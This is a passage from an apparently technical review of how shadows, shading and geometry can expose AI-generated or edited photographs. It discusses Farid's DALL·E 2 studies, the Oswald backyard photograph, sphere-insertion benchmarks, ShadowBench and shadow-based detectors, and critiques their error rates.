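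The experiments don't give a single angle below which people miss errors, partly because they measure different angles. Lopez-Moreno and colleagues and Tan and colleagues give the angle between two lights in the scene, while the lamppost experiments give the angle between two shadows in the picture. Perspective can make these very different. Suppose a camera is 1.6 metres above level ground and a short post stands 6.4 metres away, in the middle of the frame. Near the post, a line on the ground pointing towards the camera looks about a quarter as long as the same line lying across the picture. If the post's shadow lies straight across the picture, moving the sun 30 degrees around the compass turns the shadow by only about 8 degrees in the picture. If the shadow points towards the camera, the same move turns it by about 67 degrees. Many people would probably miss the 8-degree change, but almost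 anyone would notice the 67-degree one.

Shadow lines can expose much smaller errors. In the earlier three-object example, the forged shadow was off by only about 4 degrees, which an examiner could detect in a sharp picture. People who rotated the lamppost's shadow were off by more than 10 degrees about half of the time, so probably few of them would object to a 4-degree error. For cast shadows with sharp corners, measurement can therefore catch errors from a few degrees up to the 40 degrees or so that some viewers accept. Measuring the sun's height is also useful when the focal length is known.

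Measurement has much less of an advantage with shading. People begin to notice differences in light direction at 20 to 40 degrees, and estimates from shading are often not much more precise. If half of an examiner's estimates are within 10 degrees of the truth, the estimates for two objects under the same light will still differ by 30 degrees or more about 15% of the time. The typical errors that Giroux and colleagues measured on inserted spheres are mostly no larger than this, so many viewers would miss them, and an examiner who had only the shading would struggle to prove them.

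## Hand analyses of generated and disputed photographs

In two short studies in 2022, Farid used shadow lines and shading to examine pictures from DALL·E 2. The generator is long out of date, but the studies are still good examples of what an examiner can find by hand in a fully generated image.

### Three cubes on a pavement

For the first study, Farid chose prompts that would produce clear perspective, shadows and reflections. He asked DALL·E 2 for the three cubes on a sunny day and on a cloudy one, and it got the general difference right, with crisp shadows in the sun and none under cloud. All 25 sunny pictures failed the shadow-line test. Some errors were easy to see, such as a shadow of the wrong shape or one set apart from its cube, but most of the shadows looked plausible.

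Farid's phrase "locally consistent, but globally inconsistent" describes this pattern. Each cube on its own could have been standing in real sunlight, because its shadow has roughly the right shape, starts at the cube's base and stretches away from the light. But when the examiner extends the lines from all three cubes, each cube's lines imply a different position for the sun. An examiner therefore learns more from comparing objects far apart in the picture than from drawing extra lines on one of them.

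The mismatch between floors and counter-tops in Farid's kitchens is the same kind of fault. He points out that building the counter at an angle to the tiles wouldn't explain it. The edges of any level surface should converge somewhere on the horizon that the floor defines, and the counter-tops' edges didn't.

The generator did much worse with mirrors. Farid requested 25 pictures of a toy dinosaur and its reflection in a vanity mirror, and in all but three the reflection obviously didn't belong to the scene. He drew lines from object to reflection on two of the better pictures, and both failed the geometric test. He suggests that reflections were less common than shadows in the training pictures. A geometric test adds little when anyone can see the mistake, so the cubes matter more to a forensic examiner.

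Farid also proposed that companies design their generators to make slight perspective errors. People judge perspective poorly, so viewers would overlook the errors, but examiners could measure them.

### Spheres in a garden

The second study used shading. Farid generated 50 pictures of a concrete sphere in a garden and found 50 photographs of the same subject through a web search, mostly from garden-supply shops. A sphere's outline determines its whole shape, so a program could fit a circle to the outline and calculate the surface normal at every pixel. This avoids the errors in shape that weaken the same method on faces. The program then estimated the nine lighting coefficients for each sphere and divided them by the ambient coefficient to remove differences in overall brightness.

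The generated lighting resembled the real lighting fairly well, with an R² of 0.80 (0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one). However, this figure is based on only eight pairs of medians, one pair for each remaining coefficient. It describes the typical picture, and individual generated pictures varied more than the photographs did.

The largest difference was in the pattern $3z^2-1$, whose median coefficient was 0.09 for the generated spheres and −0.13 for the real ones. A higher value makes the middle of the visible half of a sphere brighter relative to the rim. Farid interprets the higher value for the generated spheres as unnatural light from in front of the camera and behind it. Shops may have a typical way of photographing garden ornaments, which could account for some of the gap.

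He then generated ten pictures of gardens with several matte grey spheres on the ground and compared five spheres in each, for a total of 100 pairs. The R² between spheres in the same picture was 0.54 for the ambient coefficient, 0.69 for the first-order coefficients and 0.65 for the second-order ones. The ambient figure may be low only because some spheres were a paler grey than others. Among the other coefficients, those for light from the front or back agreed least. An examiner who has only outlines to work with can't detect this disagreement, because an outline contains no information about those coefficients.

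Farid concludes that lighting is less consistent within a generated picture than between generated pictures and photographs. The comparison is not quite fair, because medians of 50 pictures are much steadier than measurements of single spheres. If two spheres sat under identical light but measurement error accounted for 17% of the variation in each sphere's coefficients, their R² would be about 0.69, the same as Farid's first-order result. Stains on the concrete or light reflected from the grass could cause some such error. The study had no photographs of real gardens with five spheres in them, which Farid would have needed to separate the generator's errors from the method's.

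### Faces, and a software company's trials

Boháček and Farid (2023) studied faces instead of spheres in *A Geometric and Photometric Exploration of GAN and Diffusion Synthesized Faces*. They fitted a three-dimensional model to each face, whether real or generated by a diffusion model or a generative adversarial network (GAN), and used it to estimate the lighting. They also examined the eyes and mouth, which generators have traditionally struggled to draw accurately. The lighting distinguished diffusion faces, but not GAN faces, from real ones, as discussed in the section on shading.

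Farid notes that another of his techniques works the other way round, on GAN faces but not on diffusion faces, so an examiner who doesn't know the generator needs both. He also concedes that fitting the models can take time and manual work. If the face model is always slightly wrong in the same way, the error largely cancels when researchers compare groups of faces, but not when an examiner is judging whether the light in one disputed portrait is natural.

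Amped Software sells Authenticate, a forensic program that includes a version of Kee and colleagues' wedge test. In 2023 the company tried the test on pictures it had generated itself, and Forensic Focus' *How To Reveal AI-Generated Images By Checking Shadows And Reflections* describes the results:

| Generator | Scene | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Midjourney | Boys playing football in a sunny street | Failed |
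| Stable Diffusion | Children's room with toys on the floor, in sunlight | Failed, especially the cradle's shadow |
| DALL·E 2 | Car accident seen from a drone | Failed |
| Midjourney | Crowded beach on a sunny day | Passed, with more than 20 constraints |

These scenes are closer to what a newsroom might receive than three cubes are. In some Stable Diffusion pictures from the trials, the wedges overlapped, but the light source was visible in the frame and lay outside the overlap. Amped treats this as an extra check and counts such a picture as fake, which is reasonable if the visible light is clearly the one casting the shadows.

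The beach image is the most informative case because Amped's staff looked hard for an error and couldn't find one. In Kee and colleagues' simulations, 20 constraints detected 80% of composites only when the two lights were at least 35 degrees apart, so smaller errors could still have been present. Amped observes that diffusion models tend to produce plausible shadows when the shadows are a little blurry, and to fail on sharp, complicated ones. That may be true, but blurry shadows also need wider wedges, so they would pass more often even if they were just as inaccurate.

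Amped Software could not get a convincing mirror reflection from any of the three generators. By late 2024 it had added a reflections filter to its program. *Amped Authenticate Update 35625* (2024) cites the company's own conference paper as evidence that commercial diffusion models still had great difficulty with reflections.

Amped Software acknowledges that some generated images have no such inconsistencies, yet calls the methods "a reliable means of identification". The company sells the tool, so it has an interest in that conclusion, and the few examples it chose can't establish it.

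### Why these studies don't give an error rate

DALL·E 2 got the shadows wrong in all 25 pictures Farid examined from one prompt. If its failure rate for that prompt had been 89%, 25 failures in a row would have happened about one time in twenty, so the true rate was probably at least that high.

The prompt was close to ideal for the examiner, though. A photograph of a demonstration might contain coats, banners and trees instead of sharp-cornered cubes, and the examiner would catch fewer mistakes in it even if the generator made the same ones in both scenes.

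A bigger gap is that Farid did not run the shadow test on genuine photographs of boxes on a pavement, and he gave no figure for how far the lines could miss before a picture failed. Lines drawn on genuine photographs would also have missed by some amount. Even if he had tested 25 and all had passed, the false alarm rate could still have been as high as 11%, or about 105 false alarms among the 950 genuine photographs in the newsroom example. To be reasonably confident that the rate was below 1%, he would have needed to test about 300 genuine photographs with no false alarms.

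Farid and Amped's staff also knew that every picture they were testing for shadows was generated. An examiner who expects a picture to fail may resolve a doubtful match in favor of failure. The corner of a cube leaves little room for this bias, which is unlikely to explain 25 failures in a row, but a cradle or a running footballer requires much more judgment.

A better experiment wouldn't be difficult to design. Someone would photograph boxes, people and street furniture in the sun, generate pictures of the same subjects, and shuffle the two sets. Two trained examiners would mark the shadows separately, without knowing which pictures were real, and apply a threshold fixed in advance. That would measure missed fakes, false alarms, and how often the examiners disagree.

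### Pictures from newer generators

Published hand analyses of newer generators seem to be scarce. A general web search for shadow analyses of OpenAI's GPT Image and Google's Nano Banana found none that counted how many pictures failed. The search did not cover archives of technical papers or FLUX.2, another recent generator, so such work may exist.

Informal inspections are easier to find. In *"Nano Banana Pro" experiment*, Herter (2026) examines a generated picture by eye and recommends looking at small regular details, such as fabric, jewellery, zips, tyre treads and wrinkles in skin. This advice is practical but does not involve measuring the light.

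Farid has become more pessimistic. Iowa Public Radio's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026) reports him saying that deepfakes have become good enough to evade tools he created. He was speaking of deepfakes generally, so it is unclear whether the shadow test is one of those tools. A profile of him in Science (2026) mentions shadows and reflections among his methods and says that sophisticated fakes increasingly test this approach. Controlled measurements, such as Giroux and colleagues' work with spheres, are the best sources of numbers on recent models.

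### The Oswald backyard photograph

The best-known disputed shadows are in a much older photograph of Lee Harvey Oswald, who was arrested for the assassination of President Kennedy in 1963. He is standing in his backyard with a pistol, a rifle of the same type as the murder weapon, and Marxist newspapers. Oswald said the photograph was a fake, and others have since argued that its shadows are impossible. Two official inquiries, the Warren Commission in 1964 and a committee of the House of Representatives in 1979, rejected the claims of tampering.

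Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Is That Photo a Fake?* (2013) explains why the shadows look wrong. A line from the shadow under Oswald's nose through his nose seems to point straight up, while a line from the shadow of his head through the top of his head points diagonally to the right. Farid at first thought the nose shadow looked "off".

The nose is a poor place to draw a shadow line because it is rounded and its shadow is short. To avoid matching points by eye, Farid built a three-dimensional model of Oswald's head and parts of the backyard and used a program to calculate where the shadows would fall. According to Live Science's *Incriminating Photo of Lee Harvey Oswald Not Faked*, he found that the sun alone could explain all the shadows.

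Pittala, Whiting and Farid (2015), in *A 3-D Stability Analysis of Lee Harvey Oswald in the Backyard Photo*, extended the model to the whole body. They gave the model Oswald's recorded height of 1.75 metres, matched the virtual camera to the type that took the picture, and adjusted the pose by hand until it fitted the photograph. Then they moved a distant light until the model's shadows best matched those in the photograph. With the light in one position, the model closely reproduced the shadow on the ground and the small shadows under the nose, lip and neck.

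They used the same model to test two other claims. Some critics thought Oswald was standing off balance, so the researchers gave each part of the body, the rifle and the pistol a realistic weight and calculated the overall centre of mass. It was well inside the area his feet supported. They then shifted the weights a million times, at random and by up to 10 centimetres, and the figure became unstable in only 0.01% of cases. The rifle's length was also consistent with that of the real weapon.

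The researchers acknowledge that several three-dimensional arrangements could produce the same flat picture. They could move both the body and the light, which gave them considerable freedom to find an arrangement that worked. But one working arrangement is enough to refute the critics' claim that none existed. The fit is also more impressive than it would be for one shadow, because the same light had to produce a long shadow on the ground and several short ones on the face.

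Farid goes further and says that Oswald's photograph is "not a composite". He bases this partly on history, arguing that such a perfect forgery would have been almost unimaginable in 1963. That argument doesn't work for a picture from 2026. He also notes that the photograph could have been staged, which no shadow test would detect.

The case shows that shadow analysis can produce false alarms. The simple version of the test suggested forgery, and the shadows were shown to be possible only through a detailed reconstruction, which few disputed photographs receive.

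### Combining shadows with other tests

Farid demonstrated a faster procedure at the TED conference in April 2025. In *How To Spot Fake AI Photos* (2025), he asks the audience to imagine an officer who has received a grainy picture of four captured soldiers, with a threat to execute them in ten minutes. He first examines the noise left after a program removes the picture's visible content. A Fourier transform, which shows the repeating patterns in the noise, revealed a star-like shape typical of AI generation. Because "no forensic technique is perfect," he then checks the vanishing points and the shadows. PetaPixel reports that all three tests pointed to a fake.

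Farid knew the picture was AI-generated, so the demonstration shows how a procedure works but does not measure its accuracy. The shadows were probably the least reliable part of the analysis. The scene is a dim room with a barred window, which is a broad light source that blurs the edges of shadows. A second lamp could also be out of sight. In a real case, these shadows would deserve less weight than those of the cubes on a sunny pavement.

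The benefit of using several tests depends on how the examiner combines their results. Suppose each of three tests wrongly flags 10% of genuine photographs, and their errors are independent. If the examiner calls a photograph fake only when all three tests flag it, 0.1% of genuine photographs will be misjudged. If one flag is enough, the figure is about 27%. An examiner who keeps running tests until the photograph fails one is following the second rule, perhaps without noticing.

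Errors in different tests are often related. Lens distortion, for example, can cause errors in both the vanishing points and the shadow lines. Noise is a different kind of evidence, so a noise test and a shadow test that agree are stronger evidence than two geometric tests that agree. The order of the tests also matters, because an examiner who has just seen a star-like pattern will find it harder to draw the shadow lines impartially.

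### Newsrooms and courts

Fact-checkers tend to use shadows as one clue among several. The British fact-checking organisation Full Fact, which published *A fact checker's guide to spotting if something is AI*, doesn't routinely use automatic detectors because it hasn't found them reliable. Its staff search for earlier copies of the picture, ask whether the event is plausible, look for inconsistencies and consult experts, including Farid.

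Reporters often don't need geometry to identify a generated photograph. In March 2023, generated pictures of Pope Francis in a designer puffer jacket, Donald Trump under arrest and Vladimir Putin behind bars spread widely online. The pictures had shadows that didn't match the objects, but they also had distorted hands and faces, which are quicker to spot and easier to explain to readers. Reporters could also check whether Trump had been arrested.

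The test is also slow for breaking news. Kee and colleagues' volunteers needed half an hour for each picture, which would be short for an investigation. GIJN's *Reporter's Guide to Detecting AI-Generated Content* says AI misinformation takes minutes to produce, while traditional fact-checking takes hours or days. A newsroom would probably reserve the test for a few important pictures.

Courts have more time, and lawyers can question the examiner about each line. Farid said in his TED talk that he had worked on photographic evidence in a capital murder case. Both he and Forensic Focus value shadow analysis because an examiner can explain it to a jury. Amped's program can document every constraint in its report.

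Under the US Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a federal judge deciding whether to admit scientific evidence can consider how often the method errs. An expert who relied on Farid's cubes or Amped's trials could easily show the jury where the lines failed to meet, but would have no measured false alarm rate to give the judge.

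## Controlled tests of how accurately current models place light and shadow

Researchers test how accurately a generator places light and shadow by having it add something to a real photograph whose lighting they already know. They can then measure the generator's error and repeat the test thousands of times. They can't measure this error in a fully generated picture, because no real sun or lamp lit the scene.

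### Grey spheres in real rooms

Giroux and colleagues ran a controlled test of shading. They started from an existing collection of about 1,000 indoor scenes, each photographed with a flash turned in 25 directions. Every scene contains a matte grey sphere and a chrome one. After removing unsuitable pictures, they had 23,023 photographs.

The researchers find the true direction of the light from the highlight on the real grey sphere, which is slightly glossy, using the same mirror rule as the eye-highlight method. They then cover both spheres with flat grey discs, so that the generator can't copy them, and ask it to paint two matte grey spheres in their place, shaded to suit the room. Another program finds the new spheres and rejects any that are cropped, hidden or not properly shaded. A fitting program then renders its own sphere and adjusts the light and material until the sphere matches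 the generated one. The generator's error is the angle between the fitted and true light directions.

The table gives the results for eight of the 16 models. Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a network, and how many it has is a rough measure of its size.

| Model | Released | Parameters | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 Fill | November 2024 | 12 billion | 11.4° |
| Z-Image Turbo | November 2025 | 6 billion | 11.9° |
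| FLUX.2 klein 9B | January 2026 | 9 billion | 15.7° |
| FLUX.2 dev | November 2025 | 32 billion | 15.8° |
| FLUX.2 klein 4B | January 2026 | 4 billion | 16.7° |
| HiDream | July 2025 | 17 billion | 24.8° |
| Hunyuan 2.1 | September 2025 | 17 billion | 28.2° |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | October 2024 | 8 billion | 34.8° |

Newer models were not reliably better. Stable Diffusion 3.5 did much worse than version 2.0, and none of the three FLUX.2 models matched the older FLUX.1 Fill. Larger models had no advantage either. Google's Nano Banana 1 and 2, the best closed models, came slightly behind the two leaders. The researchers suggest that developers train models to make attractive pictures, and that accurate light is a by-product. The newest model tested dates from February 2026, so later ones may be better.

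These errors were measured only on usable spheres, which some models often failed to produce. In one check, Z-Image Turbo produced a usable sphere 99% of the time and an early Stable Diffusion model only 48% of the time. Excluding the failures is reasonable for forensic purposes, because a forger would also throw them away.

### How much of the error is measurement

The fitting program itself had a median error of 2.6 degrees on computer-rendered spheres with known lights. On the real grey spheres, its estimate of the light direction differed from the one given by the highlight by a median of 9.4 degrees. Giroux and colleagues treat 9.4 degrees as an upper bound on their measurement error, but it is a median, so the difference was larger on half of the real spheres.

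If the measurement error is independent of the generator's error, their squares add. FLUX.1 Fill's own median error would then be between

$$\sqrt{11.4^2 - 9.4^2} \approx 6.5 \quad \text{and} \quad \sqrt{11.4^2 - 2.6^2} \approx 11 \text{ degrees}.$$

The correction hardly matters for Stable Diffusion 3.5, because its error stays at about 34 degrees or more. The benchmark therefore separates good models from bad ones convincingly, but it can't measure precisely how good the best ones are. As a check, the researchers also compared the brightness patterns on the real and generated spheres directly, without fitting a light, and got much the same ranking.

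The models matched the colour of the light more easily. Every model's median colour error was below 6, on a scale where a difference of 1 is just visible when two colours are side by side and differences above 6 look like different colours. A colour mismatch would therefore be a weak clue that an object had been inserted.

### A bias towards frontal light

Errors depended heavily on where the real light was. With the three worst models excluded, the median error was about 12 degrees for light from the front or from above, between 20 and 23 degrees for light from the left or right, and 42 degrees for light from above and behind.

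The models tended to paint spheres as if the light were less far to the side than it was. Across all 16 models, the light's true sideways angle was typically about 1.8 times the painted one, so a lamp 54 degrees to the right of the camera's direction would produce a sphere lit from about 30 degrees to the right.

An examiner who relied on outlines could miss this 24-degree error, because outlines don't show how far forward or back the light is. A cast shadow could reveal the error by pointing in a different direction across the table, but the benchmark didn't score the shadows the generated spheres cast.

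Giroux and colleagues also calculated the lighting coefficients that Farid had used on his garden spheres. They warn that light from the front or back is the hardest to measure, because a camera sees only half of a sphere, where frontal light is easy to confuse with ambient light. Farid's spheres agreed least on the front-back coefficients, so part of that disagreement may have come from the measurement rather than from DALL·E 2.

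### Two spheres in one picture

In a room, a nearby lamp lights two spheres from slightly different directions. The researchers measured the angle between those directions on each generated pair and compared it with the angle on the real pair. The median discrepancy was 5 degrees or less for 12 of the 16 models and under 14 degrees for all of them. Stable Diffusion 3.5 made the angle 13 degrees too large, and version 2.0 made it 7 degrees too small. The researchers conclude that most models adjust the light to the sphere's position in the room rather than just blending it with nearby pixels.

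The conclusion is plausible, but the numbers may make the models look more consistent than they are. Angles that were too large counted as positive errors and angles that were too small as negative errors, so a median near zero can hide large errors in both directions. The test also doesn't measure which way the light points. As the researchers acknowledge, both spheres can be lit from the wrong direction and still differ by the right amount.

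If someone has inserted two people into a photograph, comparing them with each other may show nothing wrong, because the generator may have lit both from the same wrong direction. An examiner should compare each person with something outside the edited region.

### What an examiner could catch

Unlike Giroux and colleagues, an examiner doesn't know where the light was, so they have to compare the suspicious object with another object in the same picture. The measurement of that second object has errors too.

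A rough calculation shows what this costs. Suppose the examiner measures genuine objects with a median error of 9.4 degrees, as the fitting program did, and sets a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of genuine pictures. If the errors follow a bell curve both horizontally and vertically, the share of inserted spheres above the threshold is

$$0.01^{\,g^2/s^2},$$

where $g$ is the median discrepancy in genuine pictures and $s$ is the median discrepancy in edited ones. For FLUX.1 Fill, $g$ is 9.4 and $s$ is 11.4 if the true light is known. When the examiner compares two objects, both of their errors count, so $g$ rises to 13.2 and $s$ to 14.7.

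| Model that inserted the sphere | Caught if the true light is known | Caught by comparison with one real object |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 Fill | 4% | 2% |
| FLUX.2 dev | 20% | 9% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 72% | 54% |

When the threshold is set so that the comparison wrongly flags 1% of genuine pictures, it catches barely more than 1% of fakes from the most accurate model. The true detection rate is probably even lower, because very large measurement errors are more common than in a normal distribution, and the examiner would have to raise the threshold to avoid flagging more genuine pictures. The comparison also relies on a clean grey sphere, which few photographs contain.

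The main obstacle is measuring real objects precisely. If an examiner could measure them as precisely as the program measures renderings, the comparison could catch up to about 64% of FLUX.1 Fill's spheres. An examiner can measure sharp shadows with closer to that precision, so it matters how accurately generators draw them.

### Missing and mirrored shadows

ShadowBench, the benchmark that *Where Did the Light Come From?* introduces, deals with cast shadows. It uses pairs of real photographs, one of a scene with an object in it and one of the same scene without the object. Comparing the pair shows how much the shadow darkens each pixel:

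$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\text{brightness with the object}}{\text{brightness without it}} .$$

If a patch of pavement has a brightness of 100 without the object and 40 in the object's shadow, $\alpha$ is 0.6. The researchers can then put the shadow back by darkening the empty scene by the same proportions, or leave it out.

They made three versions of each scene this way. One has the object and its correct shadow, and another has the object with no shadow. In the third, they mirrored the object and its shadow together but left the background alone, so the shadow conflicts with the light in the rest of the scene. The mirroring turned the shadow by a median of 153 degrees. An automatic filter and three human reviewers kept 458 of the 2,715 scenes.

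The researchers first used these pictures to test vision-language models, which take in images and answer questions in text. The models had to read the direction of a visible shadow, work out where a missing shadow should fall, and tell a correct picture from a mirrored one. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest on all three tasks.

| Task | Guessing | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a visible shadow as left, right or down | 33% | 89% | 93% |
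| Infer the direction of a missing shadow | 33% | 51% | 86% |
| Pick the correct picture of two | 50% | 63% | 91% |

GPT-5 picked the correct picture 54% of the time, and most of the 19 open models were at or near 50%. Many of them chose the same side of the screen almost every time. The open models averaged 80% when the wrong picture showed an object with no shadow, so they could usually tell that a shadow was missing but not that it pointed the wrong way. Asking them to reason step by step didn't help. These tests date from June 2026, so newer models may do better.

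Flipping the object also flips the shading on it, so people might have spotted the mirrored pictures without looking at the shadow. The researchers checked this by rotating only the shadow. On the 112 pairs where the edit left no obvious traces, people still chose correctly 94% of the time.

### The right side but the wrong line

The researchers then asked image generators to draw the missing shadows. A vision-language model wrote each request without mentioning the shadow's direction, so the generator had to infer it from the scene. Three people who didn't know the right answers judged where each new shadow fell. FLUX.1 Kontext, an open editing model, drew the shadow in the right direction in 85.9% of scenes. When the researchers gave it a mirrored picture and asked it to correct the shadow, it succeeded in 83.2%.

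Other generators had some of the same ability. When a vision-language model judged the results, FLUX.1 Kontext scored 80%, Google's Nano Banana Pro 79%, OpenAI's gpt-image-2 73% and the open model OmniGen2 61%. Three students who tried to infer the direction of the missing shadows scored 86%, so the best generators are roughly as good at this as people.

However, "right direction" is defined loosely here, because there were only three possible answers. "Right" and "down" each cover 90 degrees, and "left" covers 180, so a shadow could be tens of degrees off and still count as correct.

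The earlier example with three objects shows how such a score can miss an error. The first object stands at (300, 660), and the tip of its shadow is at (250, 700), so the shadow points left and down. Suppose a generator draws the tip at (200, 700) instead. The shadow still counts as "left", but its direction on the print has changed by 17 degrees. The line from the new tip through the object's top at (300, 400) reaches the height of the light at $x = 700$, which is 200 pixels from the light. The forgery in the original example missed by only 100 pixels and was still detectable in a sharp picture.

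The researchers didn't draw shadow lines, so ShadowBench can't show how often a generated shadow would pass a shadow-line test. It does show that gross errors are fairly uncommon with FLUX.1 Kontext, appearing in about one scene in seven. A forger would probably notice many of these and regenerate the image, leaving mostly the smaller errors that people tend to miss.

The researchers also used a generator to help the vision-language models judge shadows. FLUX.1 Kontext drew a shadow based on the scene, and the vision-language model picked whichever of the two test pictures matched it better. The open models' average accuracy rose from 51% to 74%, and the best reached 90%. This is an interesting idea for a detector, but the test was easier than a newsroom's task. One of the two pictures was always right, whereas a newsroom has a single picture to judge. The wrong shadows were also mirror images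 of real ones. If a generator had drawn the wrong shadow, a similar generator might well repeat the error and appear to confirm it.

### What generators encode about a scene

Studies of generators' internal workings help explain why their light is often roughly right. Anand Bhattad and colleagues, in *StyleGAN knows Normal, Depth, Albedo, and More* (2023), examined StyleGAN, a generative adversarial network that turns a list of numbers into a picture. Adding a fixed set of offsets to those numbers made it produce a map of the scene's depth instead, and other offsets produced maps of the surface normals, the shading, and the albedo, which is a surface's own colour without the effect of light. StyleGAN had never trained on such maps, though the researchers used existing estimation programs to find the offsets. Its depth maps were slightly better than those of a specialist program, and its normals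 were slightly worse.

Du, Kolkin and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Models*, extended this to several types of generator. They added a small number of weights to each network (0.17% of the original number for Stable Diffusion) and trained only those weights so that the network would output the maps. After training on 4,000 examples, Stable Diffusion had a median error of 12.5 degrees in surface normals on real photographs. The specialist program that had provided its training labels had a median error of 13.4 degrees but a lower mean error. The same procedure failed on a copy of Stable Diffusion with random weights, so the information must have come mostly from learning to generate pictures.

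Du and colleagues also found that better generators gave more accurate maps, among three early versions of Stable Diffusion and among three face generators. Giroux and colleagues found no such improvement in the accuracy of light direction. The two results are compatible, because a model can represent the shape of a sphere well and still get the direction of the light wrong. The studies also cover mostly different models, and three versions of one generator are weak evidence of a trend.

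Evidence about how generators represent shadows internally is harder to interpret. Zhan and colleagues used Stable Diffusion's internal features to match shadows to their objects, with an AUC of 0.954. But features from OpenCLIP and DINOv2, which recognise images and can't generate them, gave 0.949 and 0.958. Matching shadows to objects evidently doesn't require the ability to generate images, and a classifier may be able to match many shadows correctly by choosing the nearest object.

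None of these studies measured a generator's internal representation of where the light is. Chen and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion uses depth information when it makes a picture, but they left lighting to future work. Du and colleagues concede that it is still unclear how generators use the information they encode.

### Outdoor light and whole generated scenes

The sphere benchmark covers only indoor scenes. Some evidence on outdoor light comes from specialised models that add a shadow to an object pasted into a photograph. *Embedding Physical Reasoning into Diffusion-Based Shadow Generation Under the Sun and Sky* (2025) describes one that estimates the main light and the shadow it should cast, then uses the estimate to guide a diffusion model. Its shadows were closer to the real ones than those of an earlier specialised model, with 19% less error around the shadow in photographs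 where other objects had visible shadows and 31% less where they didn't.

The earlier model did worse on photographs without other shadows, which suggests that it used existing shadows as a guide. If general-purpose generators do the same, their least accurate shadows will tend to be in pictures that have no genuine shadow for an examiner to compare. The two groups contain different photographs, though, so something else may explain the gap. The scores are also based on pixel comparisons, using the best of five attempts for each photograph.

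Tests of whole generated pictures usually use another model as the judge. *Qwen-Image-Bench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 generators, including GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2.0, on 1,000 prompts. A vision-language model trained on ratings by 80 annotators with art degrees scored each picture on 56 criteria. On "physical logic", the best generator averaged 31.9 out of 100 with the Chinese prompts. A picture got 0 for a clear defect, 60 for a pass and 100 for excellence, so the best generator must have failed on at least 47% of the pictures to which the category applied.

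Recent generators evidently still make many physical mistakes, but a single score for physical logic can't show how many involve light. This kind of judge may also miss wrong shadows, since vision-language models did very badly on ShadowBench. Training on human ratings would help only if the annotators had noticed the errors. Giroux and colleagues similarly criticize PhyBench, an earlier benchmark in which GPT-4o scored the pictures, for checking whether an optical effect is present rather than whether it is physically correct.

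Insertion tests avoid this problem because they have a real sphere or shadow to compare with, but their error rates don't carry over to pictures generated from scratch. Suppose a generator tends to light objects from the front. Two spheres that it adds to a photograph of a real room are both wrong if they are lit 25 degrees too far towards the front, but if it generates the whole room, the same spheres are consistent with a lamp in that position, and no lighting check could detect an error.

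Generating a whole scene could also be harder than adding to a real photograph, because the model has to produce all the shadows, highlights and shading itself and keep them consistent, without correct ones as a guide. DALL·E 2 failed to do this with three cubes. Neither the sphere benchmark nor ShadowBench measures how much later models have improved at this task, because most of each picture was already a photograph.

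## Automatic detectors that use shadows and geometry

A fully generated picture has no true light direction to compare with, but researchers know which pictures they generated and can use those labels to train and test an automatic detector on hundreds of thousands of whole scenes. Sarkar, Mai and colleagues (2024) did this in *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!* with three detectors that receive a picture's geometry but not its pixels. They conclude that current generators can't reliably reproduce the geometry of real images.

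### The pictures and the filter

The researchers collected 400,000 photographs of bedrooms, dining rooms, kitchens and living rooms, and 125,000 outdoor photographs, mostly of streets. They used software to caption each photograph and image generators to make new pictures from the captions, so the real and generated sets had similar subjects. The four main generators were Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), Kandinsky 3, DeepFloyd IF and PixArt-α.

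A detector could separate real photographs from generated ones by traces in the pixels that have nothing to do with geometry. To guard against this, the researchers trained an ordinary image-recognition network on the pixels of real photographs and Kandinsky pictures. On indoor scenes its AUC was 0.99. They then set aside the test pictures on which the network did no better than chance (the "unconfident" set) and those it got wrong (the "misclassified" set). Of 315,000 generated indoor pictures, 13,840 went into the unconfident set and 5,756 into the misclassified set.

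The filter is a sensible precaution, but it makes comparing the geometry detectors with the pixel network on these hard sets meaningless. The geometry detectors did better, but they were almost certain to, because the researchers chose pictures that the pixel network had failed on.

### Three classifiers that never see the picture

The shadow classifier uses an existing program to find objects and their shadows and output them as masks, which are plain silhouettes. A network receives only the masks and scores how likely the picture is to be AI-generated.

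The perspective classifier uses a "perspective field", an estimate for every pixel of which way is up and how far the line of sight is above or below the horizon. The line classifier receives the straight edges that another program finds in the picture, each given only as the coordinates of its endpoints.

All three networks learned from the labels "real" and "generated", and nobody marked which shadows were wrong. The paper mentions "geometric heuristics" for judging shadows, but it doesn't describe calculating a light projection point or testing whether one light could have cast all the shadows.

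### How well the shadow classifier did

Sarkar and colleagues report AUCs from 0.72 to 0.97 for the three classifiers on the filtered pictures. The 0.97 is puzzling because the best score they give for any hard set is 0.84, from the perspective-fields classifier on outdoor scenes. The range may be left over from an earlier draft, which reports the same range for classifiers trained on a different generator. In the final version, the shadow classifier's best reported score on a hard set is 0.80, for indoor and outdoor scenes combined.

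The draft gives more detail about shadows. Its classifiers trained on SDXL pictures, and its full test set contains only pictures that had already passed an older detector and a filter based on colour. The shadow classifier's AUCs were:

| Test set | Indoor | Outdoor | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full test set | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Pixel network at chance | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Pixel network wrong | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.79 |

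The study's most convincing result is that the scores fall only slightly from the top row to the bottom, so the shadow classifier must get most of its information from something the pixel network doesn't use.

The draft also reports results for images from generators that the classifier hadn't trained on. For indoor images, its AUC was 0.80 for Kandinsky 2, PixArt-α and Adobe Firefly, 0.76 for DALL·E 3 and 0.65 for DeepFloyd. For outdoor images, it ranged from 0.79 for Kandinsky 2 to 0.55 for PixArt-α.

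The supplement to *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!* reports a harder test of the final version, which was trained on Kandinsky 3 images. The real pictures were 500 indoor and 500 outdoor photographs from social media and other websites, dated between May 2023 and March 2024. The fake pictures were generated from captions of recent photographs.

| Unseen generator | Shadows, indoor | Shadows, outdoor | Pixels, indoor | Pixels, outdoor |
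|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixArt-α | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| SDXL | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| DeepFloyd IF | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.74 |

The pixel network did better in every case, so outside the hard sets it would have been the better choice for simply detecting these pictures.

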